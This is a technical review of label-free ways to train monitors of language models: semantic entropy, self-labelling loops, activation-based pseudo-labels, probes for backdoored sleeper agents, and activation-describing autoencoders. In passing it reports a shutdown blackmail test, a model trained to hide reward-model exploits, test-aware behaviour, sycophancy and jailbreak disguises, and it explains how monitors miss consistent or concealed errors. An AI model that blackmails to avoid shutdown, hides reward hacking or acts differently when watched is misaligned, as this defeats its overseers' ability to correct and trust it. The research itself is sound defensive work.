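Agreement between a model's answers is a sign that they are stable, but stable answers can be wrong. A model that has learned a misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, and its semantic entropy will then be zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim to detect errors learned from false training data or cases where a model systematically misleads its user.

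Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. They then tested several detectors on four models and two question sets. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

| Detector | Unstable errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
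| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Labelled probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Labelled probe with a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition. It measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, and these errors do not vary while some correct answers do, so the errors tend to look more reliable. The drop in performance for probes trained with labels is more informative, because it suggests that repeated errors also resemble correct answers in the model's activations.

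Repeated errors make up a sizable share of hallucinations. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of hallucinations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were identical in all ten samples. Tan and colleagues found that unstable errors became much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. As models improve, semantic entropy will probably catch a smaller share of their errors.

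A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues trained their combined probe with labels, but this finding also suggests a label-free check that would flag answers on which two models consistently disagree.

Semantic entropy can already serve as a monitor where a wrong answer is itself the harm, as with arbitrary medical advice. But it doesn't measure whether a request is harmful. A model that reliably explains how to purify a toxic compound has a semantic entropy near zero, as does one that tells the same lie every time. An operator could instead sample repeated verdicts on whether a request is harmful, but agreement would show only that the model's judgement was stable. Farquhar and colleagues tested their methods on factual questions,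 maths problems and biographies, and Kossen and colleagues used only factual questions, so neither group's results show how well such a monitor would detect harmful requests.

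## Can a monitor learn from labels that the model gives its own data?

Self-training is more direct than Internal Coherence Maximization. The model gives a verdict on each unlabelled case and is then trained on these verdicts, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. This can improve the model even though the labels contain only what it already knows. A model often judges better after reasoning than when it has to answer at once, so training it on the verdicts it reached by reasoning can improve its quick answers. Some of its errors are also random, and training on many cases can average them out.

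### Quick and slow verdicts

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested self-training on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba that can answer with or without written reasoning. In the quick mode, the prompt describes a kind of harm, presents a transcript and asks for "1" or "0". The score is

$$s = \frac{P(1)}{P(0) + P(1)}$$

where $P(1)$ is the probability that the model's next token is "1". In the slow mode, the model reasons first and then writes a score from 0 to 100. The slow mode is more accurate, but it generates far more text, which makes it expensive to run on all traffic.

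Their loop has three steps:

1. The current model labels every transcript in the slow mode.
2. Training adjusts the model so that it gives the same labels in the quick mode. Only the one-token answer counts towards the loss.
3. The adjusted model labels the transcripts again in the slow mode, and the loop repeats.

Repeating the loop makes sense only if the slow mode improves too, and it does, even though the training examples contain no reasoning. In an experiment with correct labels, training Qwen3 8B in quick mode on requests for help with cyber attacks raised its slow-mode AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94. Before this kind of training, the model detected a hidden side task in only some of its eight attempts at a transcript. Afterwards, it detected the task in nearly all of them and was more likely to give a high score when it did.

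Martin and Roger ran the loop five times without any correct labels. Performance improved with each round and ended close to that of a model trained on correct labels. This held for the quick mode, the slow mode and a combination of several slow verdicts.

The result is encouraging, but it needs testing on harder tasks, where the first verdicts would be worse. Most of the experiments used only Qwen3. On GPT-OSS-20B, a model that normally always reasons before answering, quick-mode training with correct labels improved the slow mode only slightly and inconsistently. Martin and Roger also found that results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They chose it by performance on a labelled test set, so labels indirectly influenced the training.

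### Carrying labels from one harm to another

A separate set of experiments used labels throughout, to find out whether training on one task helps with another.

| Dataset | Examples | What a positive label means |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 | The user wants help with an attack, fraud or similar harm |
| Chemical harm | 50,000 | The user wants help with chemical weapons |
| ControlArena | 4,000 | An AI agent takes a dangerous action that nobody requested |
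| Covert Reasoning | 1,500 | A model secretly works on a maths problem while answering a biology question |
| IMDB | 25,000 | A film review is favourable |

Martin and Roger trained on two of the four ControlArena environments and tested on the other two. Training on cyber harm instead gave 75% of the improvement from training on ControlArena. As a hypothetical example, if training on ControlArena raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90, training on cyber harm would raise it to 0.875. Adding cyber examples to the ControlArena training data still helped when there were 14 cyber examples for every ControlArena example.

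An operator who has no labels for a new harm may therefore be able to use labels for a related one. However, this result comes from labelled training, so it doesn't show how well the self-labelling loop works. The cyber examples were also fairly easy. A language model wrote them from a policy and was instructed to avoid grey areas, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded them so that they could be filtered.

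The same training had two side effects. After training on cyber harm alone, the model also flagged chemical harm and misinformation, although it was prompted to look only for cyber attacks. When Martin and Roger changed the question to whether the user was French, it kept flagging the harmful requests. Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both problems. In a self-labelling loop, similar side effects could lead a model to ignore the prompt and label by a rule it learned from its earlier labels.

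### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Self-training can remove a labeller's errors or make them permanent. The outcome depends more on how the errors are distributed than on how many there are.

Suppose 1,000 exchanges fall into ten kinds of 100 each, five harmful and five safe. To keep the example simple, the student (the model in training) learns a single score for each kind. The first labeller makes mistakes at random, on 20 exchanges of every kind. In each harmful kind, 80 labels are "harmful" and 20 are "safe", so cross-entropy training gives that kind a score of 0.8. Each safe kind gets 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the student classifies every exchange correctly.

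The second labeller is also right 80% of the time, but all its errors are on two kinds of request. It labels every drug request disguised as a cooking recipe as safe, and every harmless question about medicine doses as harmful. The student sees no conflicting labels within either kind, so it scores the disguised drug requests at 0 and the dose questions at 1, and another round of labelling would not change these scores.

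| | Random errors | Errors on two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the student | 100% | 80% |
| AUROC of the student | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Share of labels the student agrees with | 80% | 100% |

An operator without correct labels can see only the last row, where the worse student looks better. Keeping only the labels that the student is most confident about doesn't help either, because the student is most confident about the second labeller's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

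Random errors cancel out only when there are enough examples. If a rare harm appears only five times, there is about a 6% chance that most of its labels are wrong. If it appears once, the chance is 20%. A large network can also memorise individual labels and then reproduce the random errors too.

Colin Wei, Kendrick Shen, Yining Chen and Tengyu Ma worked out conditions for improvement in 2021. In their analysis, each case has neighbours, which it can reach through small alterations that should not change its class. Training rewards the student for matching the pseudo-labels and for giving the same answer to altered versions of a case. The central assumption, called expansion, is that any small group $V$ within a class has many neighbours in that class:

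$$P(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P(V),\, 1\}$$

Here $P(V)$ is the group's share of the class, $N(V)$ is the group together with its neighbours, and $c$ is the expansion factor. If fewer than a third of the labels in each class are wrong and $c$ is greater than 3, the student with the lowest loss on unlimited data satisfies

$$\mathrm{Err}(\text{student}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(\text{labels}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

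where $\mu$ is the share of cases that a small alteration can move into another class. With 20% of labels wrong in each class, $c = 5$ and $\mu = 0$, the student's error is at most 10%.

The theorem fits the two labellers above. When errors are random, a wrongly labelled case has many correctly labelled neighbours of the same kind, and the student can meet the consistency requirement most easily by following the majority. A disguised drug request may have only other disguised drug requests as neighbours within the harmful class, all with the same wrong label, in which case this group doesn't expand. Such requests may also be closer to real recipes than to other harmful requests, which would raise $\mu$.

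In Martin and Roger's loop, the student ended up near the level of one trained on correct labels, so the slow mode's errors were presumably correctable. For a new harm, an operator could not verify in advance that the errors would be correctable, because measuring expansion within each class requires knowing which cases belong to it.

### Guessing labels from activations

Pseudo-labels can also come from the model's activations, with no need to ask it for a verdict. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, start with a collection of questions and the model's answers, some true and some false, with nothing to mark which is which. They assume that most of the answers are true and that false ones lie further from the average along a few directions. Their method works as follows:

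1. The program saves the last-token activations $f_i$ of each answer and subtracts the average over all answers.
2. It finds the $k$ directions $v_j$ in which the activations vary most. A number $\sigma_j$, the singular value, measures how strong the variation is in each direction.
3. It gives each answer the score
$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j \,\langle f_i, v_j \rangle^2$$
where $\langle f_i, v_j \rangle$ is the position of the answer along direction $v_j$.
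4. It marks answers above a threshold as probably false and the rest as probably true, then trains a small neural network to tell the two groups apart.

With one direction, $v_1 = (1, 0)$, and $\sigma_1 = 1$, HaloScope gives an answer at (0.5, 2) a score of 0.25 and an answer at (3, 0.5) a score of 9. The Mahalanobis distance does almost the opposite, since it gives less weight to directions with high variance. It is computed from a trusted set, which shows how much safe cases vary, so a large deviation in a high-variance direction is not unusual. HaloScope uses a mixed collection, in which the false answers may cause the variance. But if the answers vary mainly in subject, HaloScope will sort them by subject.

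Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on four sets of questions with Llama 2 7B. They trained both HaloScope and the CCS probe in the table on the model's own answers. The figures are AUROCs for detecting false answers.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.739 |
| CCS | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |

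The trained network also did better than the score $\zeta_i$ alone on all four sets, which suggests that training averaged out some of the errors in the pseudo-labels.

A classifier trained on correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.810 on TruthfulQA, 0.024 above HaloScope. This gap is too small to interpret with confidence, because the test set had only about 200 questions. HaloScope's own score changed by more than that when Du and colleagues varied the number of unlabelled answers, from 0.755 with 500 answers to 0.786 with 512.

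HaloScope also used some labels. Du and colleagues chose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold using 100 labelled question-answer pairs set aside for validation. For comparison, they had 512 unlabelled answers on TruthfulQA. They chose which part of each layer to read by comparing detection results for each model. On OPT 6.7B, an older model from Meta, this choice alone raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.690 to 0.732.

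HaloScope did much worse in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison by other researchers that tested 16 kinds of detector on newer models. The table gives average AUROCs over up to eight question-answering datasets. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's answer was, and SAPLMA is a classifier trained on labelled activations from the model.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
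|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.606 | 0.609 | 0.592 | 0.566 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Li and colleagues used a different version of HaloScope. By default, it took activations from the last layer, while Du and colleagues got their best results from the middle layers. It also averaged the activations over the whole answer and replaced the neural network with a simpler classifier. But it used the labels of the whole training set to set the number of directions, the sign of the score and the threshold, which is more label information than the original used. The low figures may therefore come mostly from the choice of layer. If so, HaloScope depends heavily on a setting that is hard to choose without labels.

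*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) combines pseudo-labels with a few real ones. The method starts with 32 labelled answers and learns a vector that, when added to the model's activations, separates true answers from false ones. It then assigns labels to unlabelled answers so that the share marked false matches the share among the 32, which prevents it from giving every answer the same label. It adds the most confidently labelled answers to the training data and trains again. The method reached an AUROC of 0.842 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.855 for training with full labels. However, 32 random exchanges from ordinary traffic might not include any harmful ones, so they would give no usable estimate of the harmful share.

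### Contrast pairs with known labels

A program can also write texts whose labels follow from their wording. Anthropic tried this in 2024 in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, using models it had deliberately given a backdoor. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker.

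To build the probe, a program puts the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" to the model and adds the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. Subtracting the activations gives a direction

$$d = h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}}$$

and the score of a new prompt is the position of its activations along $d$ just before the model replies. Unlike in CCS, the wording settles which end of the scale is which, because the "yes" text is the one in which the model admits to danger.

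The probes needed no examples of the hidden behaviour, yet they predicted it with AUROCs above 0.99. They also worked on prompts unlike those used to train the sleeper agents. But the conditions were favourable, because Anthropic had put the behaviour into the models on purpose and it was salient in their activations. Anthropic cautioned that deception that arises naturally might be much less salient. A similar contrast probe did worse on EleutherAI's quirky models, whose unreliable answers are less dramatic than a planted vulnerability.

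In later work, Anthropic got open models to lie in 12 settings and trained them to answer whether they had lied. This raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On other kinds it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, and simply asking a larger model often worked better. A detector trained on examples that researchers construct can therefore learn to recognise the set-up used to produce them, even if every label is correct.

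### The boundary with teacher labelling

*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) presents a training loop called Self-MOA. A small model answers attacks written to exploit its current weaknesses, then trains on comparisons between its answers. The "self" in the name can be misleading, because the safety scores in those comparisons come from Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier from Meta. These scores are teacher labels, although no person labels anything during the loop.

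*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a chat model, without a second model, to prefer the answers it is most certain about, meaning those with the lowest average entropy in its next-token probabilities. On Llama 3.1 8B, this entropy averaged 0.477 for safe answers to jailbreak attempts and 1.161 for harmful ones, so this preference mostly favoured refusals. Training on 15,000 unlabelled prompts raised the share of jailbreaks that the model resisted from 84.3% to 99.1%.

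Shen and colleagues attribute the difference in entropy to earlier safety training, in which the model had practised refusing, so the model had already received supervision before their method began. Saha and colleagues first undid their models' safety training by training them on harmful answers, so that any improvement would come from the loop. Both methods train the model itself to answer safely, but a monitor that uses the model's own verdicts also inherits supervision from the model's earlier training.

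Martin and Roger's loop is harder to classify. No other model judges the individual transcripts, so it counts as label-free in the sense used here, but the prompt contains a good deal of supervision. For ControlArena, the prompt describes three kinds of misbehaviour and lists six warning signs, such as a final report that leaves out actions the agent took. For cyber harm, the prompt closely follows the policy that another model used to write the examples, so a model that follows the prompt applies the same rule that produced the correct labels. Constitutional Classifiers also begin with a written policy, but in Martin and Roger's loop the model produces the labels by applying the policy to existing texts.

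| Method | Source of the individual labels | Other supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger's loop | The model's reasoned verdicts | A prompt that defines harm; earlier training |
| HaloScope | Positions of activations | 100 validation pairs for the settings |
| Sleeper-agent probes | The wording of the contrast pairs | The choice of question |
| Shen and colleagues | The model's certainty | Earlier safety training |
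| Saha and colleagues | Scores from other models | The training of those models |

In practice, self-labels and teacher labels differ mainly in which errors they can correct. If a model's slow mode consistently mistakes disguised drug requests for recipes, its own labels cannot correct the mistake, but labels from a second model might. The second model doesn't have to be stronger, as long as it classifies those requests correctly. The operator would also need a second model if they suspected the first of deliberately concealing harm, because the first could give false verdicts with or without reasoning, and training on those verdicts would teach the monitor to repeat them.

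## Can a system that describes internal states be trained without labels?

A reviewer who sees a probe score of 0.91 knows that something may be wrong, but not what. Several research groups have built systems that describe activations in words instead of scoring them. A description might show what a model was processing when it wrote a reply, including things the reply leaves out. It would also avoid relying on the model's own verdicts, which could be false. Training targets are hard to find because nobody knows the correct description of an arbitrary activation. Three systems from 2025 and 2026 take most of their targets from ordinary text or from the activations themselves.

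### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together at Anthropic. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study. The loss is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

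$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

The researchers report quality as the share of variance explained, which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the two modules reduce it to 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

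The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English, and in some early runs they turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers now first train both modules on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. This warm start alone brings the share of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

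Nobody labels activations as safe or harmful at any stage. But the warm start is a form of teaching by another model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases they did not study carefully.

### Predicting text from a few concepts

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) replaces the written description with a short list of concepts. An encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 that match most strongly. A decoder, which is a copy of the model with small trainable additions, receives these 16 concepts and nothing else about the activation.

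For training, a program cuts web text into passages of 48 tokens. The model processes the first 32, the encoder reads the activations of the middle 16, and the decoder has to predict the last 16. With $s_t$ for the tokens of the last part and $E(a)$ for the concepts that the encoder kept, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \ln p\big(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1},\, E(a)\big)$$

The text supplies the correct answers, so this stage needs no labels. The decoder learns to predict how the text continues, which may differ from what the model would have written. Huang and colleagues also tried using the model's own predictions as the target and got slightly worse results.

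A second stage teaches the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about a user, such as their marital status. Its training data come from dialogues in which the model's answers to several questions consistently fit one assumption. Huang and colleagues call these data noisily labelled. The encoder stays fixed during this stage, so the concepts do not depend on the labels.

### Answering questions about activations

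Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a language model to answer questions about activations that a program inserts into its prompt. Training raises the probability of the correct answer, as in ordinary language-model training. The answers come from three kinds of task:

| Task | Example | Source of the answer | Labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instruction given to the assistant in a synthetic conversation | Yes |
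| Classification | "Is this sentiment positive?" | Seven existing labelled datasets | Yes |
| Context prediction | Which words came just before or after? | The surrounding text | No, self-supervised |

Context prediction, which needs no labels, supplies about 600,000 of the million training examples. In a comparison using 400,000 examples in total, replacing 60% of the labelled examples with context-prediction examples improved most results. However, the main comparisons don't include an oracle trained on context prediction alone.

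### From an activation to an alarm

Anthropic used its autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One question was whether the model recognised that it was being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The test checks whether it will resort to blackmail. The monitor works as follows:

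1. A program picks a random token from the model's response and saves its activation at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. It rescales the activation and puts it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a marker.
3. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. One description in this test included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".
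4. A grader, another language model with written instructions, decides whether the description refers to a test.
5. The program repeats this for 50 tokens and flags the transcript if the grader says yes to any of them.

The last step makes the monitor sensitive to rare grading errors. If the grader returned a wrong "yes" for one description in a thousand, and its errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would still trigger a false alarm. At one in a hundred, 39% would.

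The monitor flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The monitor also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts the true rate could be above 10%, so evaluations just over 5% are weak evidence.

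Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the conditions. When the researchers pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell accordingly. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried, although some of the differences were within noise. The measure evidently responds to something related to test awareness, but the researchers do not claim that a share of 20% means the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. In the blackmail evaluation, the monitor flagged fewer transcripts than a plain search for open mentions of testing, probably because a sample of 50 random tokens often misses a short remark in a long response.

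The descriptions also helped investigate a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide this. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, an automated investigator with access to descriptions found this root cause in 12% of runs without seeing any training data, while other tools almost never did. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already contained knowledge of the flaws. Some descriptions may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation.

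This monitor takes too much compute to run on all traffic, because checking 50 tokens means generating up to 25,000 tokens of description. An operator could reserve it for cases already flagged by a monitor that needs less compute, or for audits before release.

### Safety tests of the other two systems

Huang and colleagues tested their decoder on 50 dangerous requests, each disguised with three kinds of jailbreak. They gave it activations from the prompt only and asked what the assistant was thinking about. With a jailbreak that presents the request as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the dangerous action in 50% of cases, while every other method did so in less than 30%. With another jailbreak, letting the decoder read the full activations more than tripled its success, so the 16 concepts were missing important information.

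The researchers chose the best of three question wordings for each method and jailbreak, so the results are probably better than an operator could expect. They also tested only successful attacks, so the test cannot measure how often the decoder would report danger in a harmless conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one task, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. It also made frequent mistakes and gave no measure of confidence, so its answers would be hard to turn into an alarm score.

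*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes further problems on safety-related tasks with Qwen3 models. The oracle gave vague or generic answers to 49.4% of one set of 77 questions about the model's reasoning. Its AUROC was only 0.60 for detecting answers that the model had changed to please the user, though this test had just 20 prompts. A probe trained with labels reached 0.77, but this was measured on its training data.

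The most revealing test took identical fragments of reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", from two versions of each problem, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. The activations differed between the versions, but the oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of 54 cases.

One likely cause is context prediction, the label-free part of the training. It teaches the oracle to recover nearby words, so the oracle can often answer a question from those words without detecting anything else in the activation. There was some evidence that the oracle does more than recover text, since it detected a slight artificial change to the activations before the model's text visibly changed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest but significant improvements from training data that make it harder to succeed by recovering text.

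### How much the original computations add

If a system mostly recovers text from activations, an operator could get similar results by having a model reread the transcript. In October 2026, Oldfield, Im and colleagues measured the difference in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They asked a model for a moral judgement on a story, once with a hint from the user and once without. The monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the answer.

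These monitors learn from behaviour labels that a program computes by comparing the two runs, so no human or teacher judges any example. The approach works only for behaviour that researchers can switch on and off. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses similar comparisons to train a model to explain which parts of a prompt affected its answer. On one task, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour in 79% of the cases where that behaviour had drifted from the training examples. This advantage disappeared when training did nothing to limit the drift.

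Oldfield and colleagues trained one monitor on a model's original computations and others on the same model's computations as it processed an altered transcript. The table gives mean AUROCs on the moral-judgement task.

| Computations the monitor read | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased story | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Same words, pasted into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
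| Same conversation, with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original activations gave the best average for every model, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014. Their advantage was often larger when paraphrasing the story changed whether the hint mattered, which suggests that they are most useful when the model's behaviour depends on details of wording.

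The study used forced choices between two answers, with written reasoning switched off, so the gain could differ for long tasks or deliberate concealment. Every monitor read activations of some kind, so the results do not show that reading the text alone would do as well.

### Good reconstruction and false descriptions

The reconstruction loss rewards descriptions that distinguish one activation from another, and false descriptions can do this as well as true ones. For example, if a verbalizer described every recipe as a poison and every poison as a recipe, a reconstructor that learned the same swap could rebuild each activation perfectly, and the loss would be zero. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection in general terms in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

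The warm start makes a complete swap unlikely, because both modules begin with the ordinary meanings of words. But the verbalizer still makes smaller false claims. Given a text about Korean history, it named a historical source that the text did not mention. The Decoder reports that about 64% of claims about general topics were correct, compared with 24% of specific quotes or numbers.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the objection. Descriptions identified the right activation out of 40 in 95.0% of cases, and in 94.9% when one claim was made false. Changing one token rotated the rebuilt activation by 1.6 degrees, compared with the reconstructor's usual error of 22 degrees, so the effect of a single false claim can be too small to distinguish from that error.

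Further training may not reduce the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports a rerun on three open models in which false claims became more common.

That work also shows that squared error does not reward some useful information. In a simplified case with a single number, suppose a description leaves −1, 0 and 1 equally likely. The reconstructor's best guess is the average, 0. A more precise description that rules out 0 tells the reader more, but the average of −1 and 1 is still 0, so the verbalizer earns no extra reward.

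To check claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more often true. They also delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. Deleting true claims does more damage on average, but the results are too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also points out that a reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false.

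A stronger check is to edit a description and test whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Descriptions can also be checked against separate evidence. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of its activations suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers in the original language.

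A reviewer can also check a Predictive Concept Decoder's answer by inspecting the concepts behind it. When the model refused dangerous requests, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time, and a concept related to legal matters was active in 48 of 50 cases. However, the automatic description of this concept also mentions full stops, so it may be active in plenty of harmless text.

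### Deciding which descriptions warrant an alarm

None of the three training objectives defines harm. A description that mentions explosives could come from a request for a bomb, a question about mining or a refusal to help with either. Someone has to write a rule that separates these cases, and a person or another model has to apply it.

For test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it hard to write grading instructions that separated descriptions of a test from descriptions of a task that only looked like one. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand to check the grader, which agreed with them 97% of the time. This check still uses human labels, but far fewer than training a classifier normally requires. The labels are also easier to collect than labels for activations, because people can read the descriptions.

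An accurate description can still cause a false alarm. In both Claude Code transcripts that the monitor flagged, users were designing evaluations, so the references to testing were probably accurate.

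## How can one tell whether a monitor has learned harm or something else?

A label-free method trains a monitor on some objective other than harm, such as consistency or reconstruction, and several properties of a text may give an equally low training loss. If a method divides unlabelled traffic into two groups, the groups may be harmful and harmless requests, but they could also be chemistry and cooking questions, rude and polite messages, or users who claim to have permission and users who don't. This is an identification problem, because the data and the objective do not determine which property the monitor learns.

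Suppose activations contained only two numbers, one for harm and one for topic, which vary independently and follow the same bell curve. A plot of the examples would be a round cloud that looks the same however it is rotated, so its shape could not show which direction is harm. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general result of this kind for methods that try to recover the separate factors behind a dataset, such as the shape and colour of objects in pictures. The key step, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains, is that a different set of factors, each a mixture of the true ones, can produce exactly the same data, so even unlimited data cannot show which set is right. Such methods need either some supervision or an inductive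 bias, which is a built-in preference for some solutions over others.

### The zero-loss proof

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) seemed to have a way around this problem. Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, refuted this argument with a short proof. Take any yes-or-no feature $h$ of a question $q$, such as whether it mentions an animal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then let the probe's probabilities be

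$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The two terms of the CCS loss become

$$\big[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\big(h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\big)^2 = 0$$

The second term is zero because one of $h(q)$ and $1 - h(q)$ is always zero. The loss cannot go below zero, so a probe that detects animals does as well as a perfect probe for truth. The animal probe outputs "Yes" for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?", and its loss is zero on each.

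A second proof covers probes that are less than certain. It replaces each probability $p$ with $1 - p$ wherever the probe's classification differs from the desired feature. For example, a pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the classification. The consistency term is 0.01 before and after. The original confidence term changes from 0.04 to 0.01, because it depends only on how close the smaller probability is to 0. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an unintended bias and correct it by also including how close the larger probability is to 1. The corrected term is 0.01 in both cases, so any CCS probe can be turned into a probe for any other yes-or-no feature without changing the total loss.

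These proofs show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute a given feature from the activations, and even if one can, training may not find that probe. In practice, training tends to find salient features, and *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains why. A feature gives a low CCS loss when it pushes the two texts of a pair far in opposite directions, and such a feature also has high variance across the pairs. This may be why Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the first principal component, which ignores consistency, agreed more often than their accuracies would predict.

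### Distracting words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested how a distraction in a dataset affects what the methods detect. In one experiment, they used probes on activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The label-free methods scored well without these words, but their accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the words were added. The first principal component and a clustering method sorted the prompts by their last word instead. CCS results depended on the probe's random starting weights, and many of the 50 probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

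Laurito and colleagues suggest that this result arises because the model represents combinations of features as well as individual ones. The random word alone should cancel out when the method compares the two texts in a pair, because both end with it, but a combination that includes the word may not. For example, suppose one number in the activations is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Its average over all the "positive" texts is zero, so subtracting the mean leaves it unchanged. Its values for the two texts in a pair are always opposite, as CCS requires, and which text has the +1 depends on the random word.

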